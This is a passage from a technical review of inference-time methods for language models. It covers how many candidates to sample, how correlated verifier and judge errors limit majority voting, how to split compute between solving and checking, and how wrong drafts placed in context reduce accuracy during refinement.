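$$\frac{a - c\,f(1-p)}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

Whether another draw helps doesn't depend on $N$. It helps if precision is above $c/(1+c)$ and hurts if precision is below that. A benchmark has an intermediate optimal $N$ only because it mixes easy and hard problems and the procedure doesn't distinguish between them.

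The researchers' own model of this has two kinds of problem. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, they estimated that 58% of problems are easy, with $p = 0.87$, and 42% are hard, with $p = 0.13$. The tests have $t = 1$ and $f = 0.25$. Putting these values into the formulas gives:

| Maximum attempts | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Reward, $c = 1$ | Reward, $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
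| 2 | 64% | 17% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | −0.41 |

Most easy problems get an accepted program on the first attempt, so one rejection raises the chance that the problem is hard from 42% to 83%. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, one accepted on the second 58%, and one accepted on the third 42%. With $c = 1$, an answer is worth returning only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct, so the procedure should stop after two attempts. With $c = 4$, the threshold is 80%, so it should stop after one. If $c$ is above about 5, it should make no attempts, although easy problems would still be worth attempting if it could identify them.

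The measured results were similar. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and replayed them in 1,000 random orders. At a penalty of $c = 4$, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At lower penalties, the best limit was much higher for the Code Llama models because their share of false accepts grew slowly with more attempts. The researchers couldn't explain this difference. A best limit below ten is therefore common on these benchmarks, but it isn't a general rule.

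Later work on other selection rules also found that most of the benefit of sampling comes from the early samples. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers for best-of-N selection. In the median set, accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of its best value by ten candidates. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) argues that extra samples can even lower accuracy. Accuracy can't fall this way under the formula for $S_N$, but it easily can with voting. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong one, a single attempt is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of three is right only 35% of the time.

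### When a second opinion repeats the mistake

When drawing more candidates no longer helps, another option is to check each one several times and take the majority verdict. This works well if the verifier's errors are random. But a verifier that accepts a wrong solution once tends to accept it again, because the mistake is plausible and the text is the same each time.

Suppose each correct candidate has a 90% chance of passing any given check. Of the wrong candidates, 40% contain a plausible mistake and pass 70% of the time, while the rest contain an obvious one and pass 5% of the time. With $p = 0.3$, majority verdicts give:

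| Checks per candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-accept rate | 90% | 97% | 99% | >99% | 100% |
| False-accept rate | 31% | 32% | 34% | 36% | 40% |
| Precision | 55% | 57% | 56% | 54% | 52% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated checks makes the likelier verdict on each candidate even more likely. The vote accepts correct candidates that a single check would have rejected by chance, and it rejects the few remaining obvious mistakes. But when each check has a 70% chance of accepting a plausible mistake, a majority of many checks will almost certainly accept it. In this example, precision is slightly higher with three checks than with one, but with nine it is lower than with one.

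Iyengar gives the general condition. Write $T_k$ and $F_k$ for the true-accept and false-accept rates of a majority of $k$ checks, with $k$ odd. Compared with a single check, $k$ checks lower precision exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

A rise in $F_k$ lowers precision only if false accepts grow by a larger factor than true accepts. In the example with very many checks, false accepts grow by a factor of 1.29 and true accepts by only 1.11, so precision falls. If correct candidates passed a single check only 60% of the time, true accepts would grow by a factor of 1.67, and the same checks would raise precision from 45% to 52%.

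To see which case applies to real judges, Iyengar sent each check at random to one of the same eight language models that had accepted about half of the wrong solutions to MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine checks instead of relying on one raised false accepts by 5% and true accepts by 3%. Precision in the limit of many candidates fell on 61% of the problems, but its average over all problems stayed at 72%. The ninefold increase in checks changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

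On GPQA's science questions, the same change cut false accepts by 25% and raised true accepts by 7%. Precision rose on 86% of the questions. Accuracy improved by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and, as already mentioned, 4.8 with 64. Most wrong answers there evidently got accept verdicts from fewer than half the judges, so voting removed them. The judges' average accuracy on a benchmark would not have predicted this. Predicting it requires several verdicts on each wrong candidate, to see whether the share of accepts is usually above or below one half.

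The eight judges in this experiment were different models, so using several models doesn't make errors independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By the survey-sampling formula for correlated observations, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

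These are judgments about language, and human readers disagree on many of the items, so the exact numbers may not apply to mathematics. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges were slightly more independent when choosing the better of two responses, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed.

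### Rejecting on a single objection

Majority vote is one way to combine checks. In the example above, accepting a candidate only if it passes all three checks would lower the false-accept rate from 31% to 14% and raise precision from 55% to 69%. The true-accept rate would fall to 73%, but drawing more candidates can make up for this.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested repeated checking on written proofs. Majority voting over the checks changed the results very little, while rejecting a proof as soon as any check found an error kept improving them. They argue that a check rarely finds a subtle error, so a majority vote discards the one that does.

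The best version also varies what each check looks at, starting with the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stopping at the first error. For GPT-5-mini on 300 graded solutions to olympiad problems, this lowered the true-accept rate from 92% to 86%, but the published scores imply that the false-accept rate fell from about 32% to 16%. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 5.4 instead of 2.8.

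Some of the rejections counted as mistakes were correct. When the researchers read 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but the benchmark counted as correct, they found that ten contained a critical error the human graders had missed, and only four of the objections were nonsense. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Rejecting a proof on a single objection is therefore much safer with a verifier whose objections are usually real.

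If a verifier raises false alarms, the remedy is to check its objections too. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model search a solution and its parts for possible errors, then judge each proposed error several times in separate calls. In each call, the model judges only whether a particular step is wrong and whether that invalidates the solution. The solution is rejected if the model confirms any one error often enough. On research-level problems, the same model separated substantial errors from false alarms with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for separating valid solutions from invalid ones.

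Adding more votes on whole solutions eventually stopped helping. On a set of Putnam competition problems, with thresholds that rejected at most 5% of the valid solutions, voting with GPT-OSS-120B filtered out 38% of the invalid ones. Checking specific errors filtered out 70%, and training the model for this task raised the figure to 90%. The thresholds came from the same solutions used to measure these results, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new problems.

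Nie and colleagues have a human expert read every solution that passes, and measure the expert's workload as the number of solutions read for each valid one, which is one divided by precision. If one candidate in 20 is valid, then at their Putnam rates the expert reads about 13 solutions per valid one after voting, 7 after checking for specific errors, and 3 with the trained model.

### Splitting a budget between solutions and checks

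Every check uses computation that could have produced more candidates. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses directly. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost as much as

$$S(1 + \lambda V)$$

solutions alone. Their trained verifier wrote checks up to twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 solutions.

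With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, best-of-N with 32 checks per solution needed only a quarter as many solutions as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. Including the checks, however, it used eight times as much computation. Beating voting's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so checks were worthwhile only when there was enough computation to go past that point. Checking compared more favorably with voting on the hardest problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%.

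Once checking is worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. In one of their fits, the best number of solutions grows as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

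These were small models from 2024, and their verifier wrote long critiques, which takes far more compute than outputting only a score. But *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a more elaborate checker. This system rewrites a solution as a chain of small steps, has language models judge every step, and gives an answer only if the whole chain passes. On 100 GPQA questions, it answered 35% of the time and was right in 87.6% of those cases, compared with 56.3% for unchecked answers to all the questions.

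The system wrote as much text per question as about eight ordinary solutions. When Gupta and colleagues used the same amount of text for eight votes and answered only the 35 questions with the most agreement, 29 answers (82.9%) were right. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test doesn't show which method is better. With 30 votes, which used about 1.6 times as many tokens in total as the checker, voting answered 41 questions and got 92.7% of them right.

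Many of the system's refusals occurred before judging. In a diagnostic run with a weaker setup, 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion never reached a judge because the model failed to rewrite the solution in the required form. Such failures lower $t$ just as wrongful rejections do, but they have to be fixed in the rewriting step, since extra checks would not prevent them.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

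The right split depends on the solver, the verifier and the problems, so Iyengar proposes measuring it. His planner, SPLIT, starts with a labelled pilot set like the one used to measure a verifier, usually with 32 candidates per problem. It estimates how solve rates and accept rates vary between problems, and how often repeated checks of one candidate make the same error. It then calculates expected success for every option that fits the budget and picks the best. The options include which models to use, how many candidates to draw and how many times to check each.

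To test this, Iyengar ran the pilot on half of a benchmark's problems and scored the chosen plan on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost compared with the best plan in hindsight, averaged over budgets from 16 to 1,024 calls per problem:

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One check per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine checks per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
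| Solutions grow faster than checks (Singhi and colleagues) | 0.05 | 1.20 |

Checking each candidate nine times does worse on both benchmarks because 64 calls then cover only six candidates, compared with 32 when each is checked once. The best fixed rule scores about the same as the planner on MATH-500, where repeated checks don't help, and about a point lower on GPQA, where they do. The planner's advantage is modest given the work of labelling a pilot, though the same pilot also measures the verifier.

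Some of the planner's larger wins are less impressive than they look. On MATH, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points, but mostly because a single sample from the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded the whole budget when budgets were small. Following this rule then produced no answer, whereas anyone with so small a budget would use the smaller model.

The planner chooses well even though its forecasts can be far off. In the MATH experiment, which used a simulated verifier, its largest forecast error averaged 11 points, but its choices lost only 0.5 points. An error that shifts every plan's forecast equally doesn't affect which plan ranks first. However, ignoring correlations between errors changes the ranking, and it raised the loss on MATH from 0.5 to 1.7 points.

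Correlated failures also limit how much a second solver can add. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B fail on many of the same MATH problems, and their solve rates have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing them added 1.6 points, compared with the 2.4 the planner predicted and the 5 it would have added if their failures were independent.

A fixed plan can also waste candidates on problems that already have an accepted one. If the answer is chosen at random from the accepted candidates, drawing more can't improve the expected result on such a problem. In simulations based on CodeContests, stopping at the first acceptance gave nearly the same success as the full plan with 5–25% less computation. Using the saved computation on problems that still had no accepted program raised success by about half a point. Early stopping doesn't suit best-of-N, which needs the later candidates for comparison.

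A simpler way to choose $N$ is to plot accuracy against $N$ on labelled problems and pick the highest point. Sarkar and Baichoo warn that the chosen point looks better than it is, because chance errors help decide which point is highest. Drawing the curve for 100 questions with up to 64 candidates each takes 6,400 answers. A standard method needs 192,000 answers to guarantee with 95% confidence that every point is within about 3 percentage points of its true value, while theirs needed 79,133.

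Even then, the guarantee covers only those 100 questions. With 64 candidates, about three quarters of the variation in whether the selected answer is right comes from differences between questions, so the precision of a forecast for new questions depends mainly on how many questions the user has labelled. Best-of-N needs few labels per question, because only a candidate that outscores all earlier ones can change the selected answer. If scores don't tie, the $k$th candidate does so with probability $1/k$, so 64 candidates for one question need only about five labels on average. When the curve is nearly flat beyond ten candidates, as it was in most of Sarkar and Baichoo's data, it makes sense to choose the smallest $N$ on the flat part, since the differences beyond it are too small to measure.

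## Deciding which earlier attempts the model may read

When more candidates and checks no longer raise accuracy, the remaining computation can go to refinement, which sometimes reaches an answer that no candidate contains. Unlike selection, refinement requires deciding which earlier attempts to include in the context of the next one.

### Parallel drafts, a short workspace, a new attempt

In Parallel-Distill-Refine, Madaan and colleagues' name for the procedure described earlier, the model writes drafts in parallel, the procedure reduces them to a workspace of limited length, and the model writes new drafts from the problem and the workspace. Only the written solutions go into the workspace, without the model's long private reasoning. Each workspace comes from the latest drafts alone, so the context doesn't grow from round to round.

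The workspace can be a summary or a few complete drafts. For the jacket problem (80 euros, down 25%, then up 25%), a summary might record that three of the four attempts put the reduced price at 60 and that they disagree about whether the rise is 15, 20 or 12. If the workspace holds complete drafts, the procedure gives the model $k$ of them, chosen either at random or by the scores the model gives its own drafts. The model is told in the prompt that the drafts are unverified and that it should write a better answer "without starting from scratch".

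Madaan and colleagues compared these options using rounds of 16, 8 and 4 drafts, with $k = 2$. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, both from 2025. With the largest thinking budget, accuracy on AIME 2025 was:

| Workspace | Gemini-2.5-Flash | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of all drafts | 87.7% | 83.5% |
| Best two, chosen separately for each new attempt | 85.0% | 77.9% |
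| Best two, the same for every new attempt | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| Two at random | 79.6% | 72.1% |

On AIME 2024, the four options scored within about 3 points of each other for each model. One problem is worth 3.3 points on these sets, so small differences mean little. The clearest difference is o3-mini's 11-point gain from a summary. A summary can draw on all 16 first-round drafts, while two random drafts may both be wrong. Three rounds of reading random drafts did not improve on the 73.5% that o3-mini scored with a single long attempt on AIME 2025, although they did help on AIME 2024.

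### Admitting only right or only wrong drafts

To isolate the effect of what the model reads, Madaan and colleagues used the known answers to control which drafts it saw. They kept the same three rounds and passed on either two random drafts, only correct drafts (when there were any), or only wrong ones.

With random drafts, o3-mini scored 82–83% on AIME 2024 and 71–72% on AIME 2025, depending on the thinking budget, while Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 83–88% and 67–81%. Accuracy rose when only correct drafts were admitted and fell sharply for both models when only wrong ones were. In one AIME 2025 setting, wrong drafts reduced it to 31.7%, less than half of what either model scored with random drafts at any budget. The solver, prompt and number of drafts were the same in each condition, so this is strong evidence that the choice of drafts affects accuracy. However, these conditions are extremes.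 On a problem the model usually solves, an ordinary selection procedure would seldom admit two wrong drafts, let alone do so after every round.

The drop was larger for o3-mini, which Madaan and colleagues take as a sign that it is worse at self-verification. They may be right, but the test can't establish this because a model can also recover from wrong drafts by ignoring them and solving the problem again. The experiment had no run without the drafts to measure how often that would succeed. The prompt discourages starting again, but one model may follow that instruction more closely than the other. Each model also read its own mistakes, and one model's may be more convincing than the other's.

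The comparison of workspaces measures more directly how well each model judges drafts. When each new attempt read the two drafts that the model had scored highest, instead of two picked at random, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by an average of 4.4 points for o3-mini and 4.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. On AIME 2024, the gains were 2.5 and 1.2 points. These gains also depend on how many good drafts were available, but they don't suggest that o3-mini was a much worse judge. Its weakness may instead be in how it handles the wrong drafts it reads.

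A correct draft doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Madaan and colleagues looked at four AIME 2024 problems that Gemini-2.5-Flash still got wrong, and gave it a wider first round and one more round:

| Problem | Correct drafts in the first round | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 32 | 7 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 0 of 32 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 3 of 32 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
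| 4 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Problems 1 and 3 had the same number of correct drafts, but only problem 1 improved. With three correct drafts among 32, a random pair contains at least one of them only 18% of the time, so the procedure has to find them before the model can use them, and even then the model may not use them. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) gave three reasoning models correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems and found that they sometimes ignored them, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong answer.

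### One or two wrong drafts

The admission test combines several rounds, so it can't show how much damage a single wrong draft does. Cheng and colleagues, who named contextual drag, measured this damage directly in 11 models on eight tasks. The tasks covered competition mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, reasoning about code, and a number puzzle. They ran GPT-5 and the Gemini models only on the competition problems.

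The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so the mistakes were those of competent solvers. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which these models had produced at least two right and two wrong solutions. This removed problems that were so easy or so hard that a draft could make little difference. In AIME 2024, for example, it left 10 of the 30 problems. Each model then attempted every problem 16 times without drafts, 16 times with one wrong draft in the context and 16 times with two. When there were drafts, they prompted the model to check them step by step, give a verdict on each and then write a complete solution.

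| Model and task | Problems | Fresh solve | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 10 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 653 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 132 | 58.2% | 35.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 13 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2024 | 10 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2024 | 16 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |

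(HMMT is the Harvard-MIT tournament.) Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics problems, and some lost far more. The losses on the large sets are the most reliable. GPT-5's loss on AIME 2025 was 12 of 208 attempts on 13 problems, so it could come from one or two of them. The strongest models therefore seem much less affected, but several had little room to fall, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test them on the tasks where the open-weight models lost most.

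A few models gained from wrong drafts, most of them only slightly. The only gains above 2 points were on HMMT 2024, where Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both with low accuracy on those problems, gained about 5 points from two drafts. Even with wrong answers, drafts from stronger solvers may have contained useful steps that these models couldn't find themselves.

Sampling more attempts from the same context doesn't restore the accuracy lost to a wrong draft. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of five attempts was correct fell from 83% to 40% when the context included one wrong draft.

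Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether the new solutions resembled the drafts. In this puzzle, the solver has to combine four whole numbers into 24, using each number once. A solution can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, a wrong draft might be $(7 + 8/8) \times 4 = 32$. Changing the plus to a minus gives the correct $(7 - 8/8) \times 4 = 24$, so the distance is 1.

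Models' solutions were closer, on average, to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they worked from the problem alone, so the drafts did influence the structure of the new solutions. Closeness isn't itself a fault, as the example shows, because a repaired version of a nearly correct draft is also close to it. The same average could also result from a slight influence on every solution or from exact copying in some and no influence on the rest. Cheng and colleagues favour the first explanation, that models follow parts of the draft's reasoning without copying it whole.

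*AhaPro* (2026) tested two more recent models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, on rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for a word or phrase. The researchers stopped each model after it had settled on a candidate answer and had information that could conflict with it. The model then continued with either its earlier reasoning in the context or only the puzzle and a standard note of the evidence. Removing the earlier reasoning made the models keep a wrong candidate less often, by 31.7 percentage points (19 of 60 cases) and 38.6 points (17 of 44). But the share of correct answers rose only slightly, because the models replaced most of the wrong candidates they abandoned with other wrong answers. When the candidate had been right, removing the reasoning caused more errors. Earlier reasoning thus still makes models from late 2026 more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong.

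### What reading adds to another attempt

Farmanfarmaian's fresh-solve comparison covers both good and bad sets of candidates. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model without the long private reasoning of most models that Cheng and colleagues tested, attempted problems from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Farmanfarmaian assembled 472 sets of four candidates, each with a known number of correct ones. The model then answered once after reading the set and once from the problem alone:

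| Correct candidates in the set | After reading all four | Fresh solve | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

The model is not shown the candidates in the fresh solve, but its accuracy there still rises down the table because sets with more correct candidates come from easier problems, so the comparison has to be made within each row. Reading the candidates lowered accuracy by 12 points when all of them were wrong and raised it by 29 when at least two were right. The gain with exactly one correct candidate looks almost as large, but it varied too much between problems to pass the study's statistical test.

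The last column also tests whether refinement does better than voting. With two or more correct candidates, voting did at least as well as reading the candidates and took no further compute. Its 7-point lead is uncertain because voting did better on only ten problems and reading on four. Reading helped most when only one of the four candidates was correct, a case in which voting usually fails.

Reading only wrong candidates lowered accuracy mainly on problems that the model could solve. On AIME problems with at least one correct answer in a pool of 24 attempts, accuracy was 52.8% when the model solved them from scratch and 33.3% after it read four wrong candidates. On AIME problems with no correct answer in the pool, accuracy was zero in both cases. Averaging over many problems that the model cannot solve would therefore make wrong candidates look nearly harmless.

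### Why the cause is still open

Earlier solutions can lower accuracy even when they contain no mistakes about the problem at hand. Farmanfarmaian tested this by replacing the wrong candidates with solutions to other problems, matched for length. In this second run, accuracy was 29.1% when the model solved the problem fresh, 17.3% when it saw wrong candidates for the right problem, and 12.7% when it saw the off-topic solutions. More than half of the wrong answers in the off-topic condition (104 of 192) repeated an answer from one of the solutions shown.

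The difference between 17.3% and 12.7% is within the margin of error, so relevant mistakes may reduce accuracy somewhat more or less than irrelevant solutions do. But most of the loss can occur without any relevant mistake. Inherited errors may therefore not explain all of it, though the Game of 24 result still shows that drafts shape later solutions.

The model may tend to repeat the answers it is shown. When Farmanfarmaian moved each candidate's answer into a separate field and replaced it with a different wrong value, the model gave one of the new values 6.8 percentage points more often than it otherwise would have. But hiding the field didn't measurably improve accuracy, perhaps because the answers often also appeared earlier in the candidates' reasoning.

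The model may also work less on the problem. It wrote 1,737 tokens on average after reading four wrong candidates, compared with 8,310 when solving from scratch. Some reduction is expected when the work appears to be done already, but irrelevant text can have a similar effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models write less reasoning for the same problems when unrelated material is in the context. In that study, Qwen3-32B's reasoning contained only brief remarks dismissing the extra text as irrelevant, and no sign of confusion about the task. Nobody has yet tested whether making the model write as much as it does from scratch would restore its accuracy.

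Simple distraction by a long context is a weaker explanation, at least for stronger models. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant context lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 2.1 points with reasoning off and by at most 0.6 with it on. GPT-5.5's average changed by about half a point at most. Individual answers changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. The irrelevant material also differed from Farmanfarmaian's material, which consisted of complete solutions that the prompt asked the model to use.

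Whether the model can reason further before answering probably matters too. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave stronger models a weaker model's wrong partial reasoning. The stronger models often backtracked from it when they could continue reasoning, but tended to keep the mistake when they had to answer immediately. A small model that stops after 1,700 tokens may behave more like a model forced to answer immediately.

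### Training a model to read drafts

All of these models read drafts without special training. *Learning to Refine*, by Wang and colleagues, presents Generative Self-Refinement (GSR), which trains a model for the task. Their 7-billion-parameter model was right 60.2% of the time when one of four candidates was correct, compared with 18.8% for voting.

The training data had two halves of 184,000 examples each. In one half, a larger teacher model solved a problem directly. In the other, the teacher read four candidate solutions from the small model and produced a better one. Wang and colleagues kept sets in which all four candidates were wrong so that the small model could learn to build a correct solution from faulty ones. They trained it to imitate the teacher on both halves, with equal weight.

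Before training, reading four candidates and voting on them both averaged 39.4% over five mathematics benchmarks. After training, reading scored 73.6% and voting 70.5%. Voting with a fifth candidate, to match the extra call that reading requires, scored 71.1%. Most of the improvement came from better candidates, since single-attempt accuracy had risen from 35.9% to 64.3%.

A smaller comparison, with 20,000 examples for each version, shows that solving and refining are partly separate skills. On AIME 2024, the version trained only to solve reached 38.3% with one attempt and 44.3% after reading four candidates. The version trained only to refine reached 26.4% and 45.0%, and the version trained on a mixture of both reached 37.5% and 51.5%.

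There are no fresh attempts to compare with the results for one correct candidate, but their success rate can be roughly estimated. If solve rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fifth attempt after $c$ successes in four would succeed with probability $(c+1)/6$. After one success that is 33%, far below the 60.2% achieved with one correct candidate, so reading the candidates very probably helped. After no successes it is 17%, well above the 5.9% that the trained model achieved on all-wrong sets. Real benchmarks contain some nearly hopeless problems, which would lower the 17%, perhaps by a lot. The recoveries from all-wrong sets therefore give no reason to think that reading the wrong candidates helped.

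The advantage of reading over voting depends on model size as well as training. Among the untrained models Wang and colleagues tested, it was larger above about 14 billion parameters and had little to do with how well a model solved problems. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 54.4% of AIME 2024 problems but did slightly worse by reading than by voting, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved only 18.6% but gained about 3 points from reading. Farmanfarmaian's model has 4 billion parameters, well below the 14-billion threshold, so its losses may overstate those of a larger model.

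Madaan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on their procedure, Parallel-Distill-Refine. In half of each batch, the model solved problems in the usual way. In the other half, it wrote four drafts, read two of them (or a summary), and was rewarded for the new answer it then wrote. The model had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning, and this further training raised its accuracy with Parallel-Distill-Refine from 75.8% to 80.8% on AIME 2024 and from 65.8% to 70.4% on AIME 2025. Its accuracy with a single long attempt also rose by about 2 points on each test, so roughly half of the improvement may come from the model getting better at solving problems in general.

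### A rule for admission

These results can be combined into a condition for when reading is worthwhile. Let $w$ be the share of admitted sets in which every draft is wrong. Let $L$ be the accuracy that the model loses on those sets, compared with a fresh solve, and $G$ the accuracy that it gains on all the others. Reading helps on average if

$$(1-w)\,G > w\,L, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad w < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

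Farmanfarmaian's figures give $L = 12$ points and $G$ between 24 and 29, depending on how many candidates are correct. Reading the candidates then beats a fresh solve as long as no more than about two thirds of the sets contain only wrong candidates. This limit comes from one small model on two competitions. It would be much lower for a model like GPT-OSS-20B, which loses 34 points from a single wrong draft, unless that model's gains were also larger.

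A verifier affects $w$ by deciding which drafts get in. On a single problem, each accepted draft is correct with a probability equal to the verifier's precision there, so a set of $k$ accepted drafts is all wrong with probability $(1-\text{precision})^k$. For the verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, which has a precision of 66% at $p = 0.3$ and 19% at $p = 0.05$, the shares of all-wrong sets are:

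| Drafts admitted | $p = 0.3$, at random | $p = 0.3$, accepted only | $p = 0.05$, at random | $p = 0.05$, accepted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 34% | 95% | 81% |
| 2 | 49% | 12% | 90% | 65% |
| 4 | 24% | 1% | 81% | 43% |

The verifier makes all-wrong sets rare on the easier problem but leaves many of them on the harder one. Reading such a set can lower accuracy on the harder problem by at most 5 percentage points, because a fresh solve would succeed only 5% of the time. $G$ and $L$ should therefore come from problems about as hard as those the procedure will run on.

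Using the average precision underestimates $w$, because $(1-\text{precision})^k$ is convex. For example, if the precision is 96% on one problem and 25% on another, two accepted drafts are both wrong 28% of the time on average, but the average precision of 61% would give 15%.

Letting the model read more drafts makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it can also add more wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts usually help, but that models can still struggle when most drafts are wrong. When every draft is wrong, a larger set can also do more harm. In Farmanfarmaian's AIME 2025 sets, accuracy after reading only wrong candidates was 25.0% with two, 22.2% with four and 3.7% with eight. The sets of eight came from harder problems, but the loss relative to solving from scratch was also largest for them, at 19 points.

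Once the verifier has accepted a draft, the procedure could return it, so refinement has to be more accurate than the accepted draft as well as a fresh solve. In the example at $p = 0.3$, an accepted draft is right 66% of the time. Suppose the model reads two accepted drafts and answers correctly 15% of the time when both are wrong. It then has to answer correctly at least 73% of the time when one or both are right to match returning one of them. At $p = 0.05$, an accepted draft is right only 19% of the time, so refinement has much more room to improve on it.

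Estimating these quantities requires one more measurement on the labelled set used to test the verifier. For each set of drafts that the procedure would admit, the model answers once with the drafts in the context and once without them, and the results are averaged separately for sets in which every draft is wrong and for the rest. The known answers are needed only for this measurement. In use, the verifier decides which drafts to admit, and it should be able to admit none. A rule that always admits the two highest-scoring drafts will admit two wrong ones whenever all the drafts are wrong, whereas a score threshold can exclude them all and let the model solve the problem afresh.

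## Limiting the harm from wrong attempts in the context

Any imperfect verifier lets some wrong drafts into the context. One safeguard is to tell the model that a draft is wrong, which assumes that the model will then ignore it. Cheng and colleagues tested this assumption by putting a warning in the prompt and, separately, by examining runs in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect.

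### Labelling the draft as wrong

In the first test, each model received one wrong draft, repeated statements that the draft's final answer was incorrect, and an instruction not to copy that answer. The model still had to look through the draft for the error before solving the problem.

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
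| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.2% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Game of 24 | 76.3% | 32.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 67.6% | 42.3% | 73.8% |

(Nemotron-32B is a reasoning model from NVIDIA, and MMLU-Redux is a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.)

Labelling the draft as wrong often recovered part of the lost accuracy, but rarely all of it. The label had no effect for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, and it made GPT-OSS-120B less accurate on all four sets of competition problems. On MMLU-Redux, however, five of six models did better with a labelled draft than with no draft. The label probably helps more there because it rules out one of a few answer options.

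Part of the trouble may come from the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng and colleagues removed this instruction from the unlabelled prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 rose from 20.5% to 42.3%. Nemotron-32B's accuracy hardly changed on HMMT 2025 and fell from 49.4% to 39.4% on GPQA. The labelled prompt kept the instruction, so the test doesn't show how GPT-OSS-20B would respond to a label alone.

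Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, used a much shorter message. They gave five older models mathematics questions with four options and then told each model only whether its answer was right. The models corrected between 17% and 41% of their wrong answers. Guessing among the other three options would correct 33%, and only two models clearly beat that. But the models had already got these questions wrong once, so they might also have done badly if they had started afresh. The message was better at protecting right answers, and every model kept at least 97% of them.

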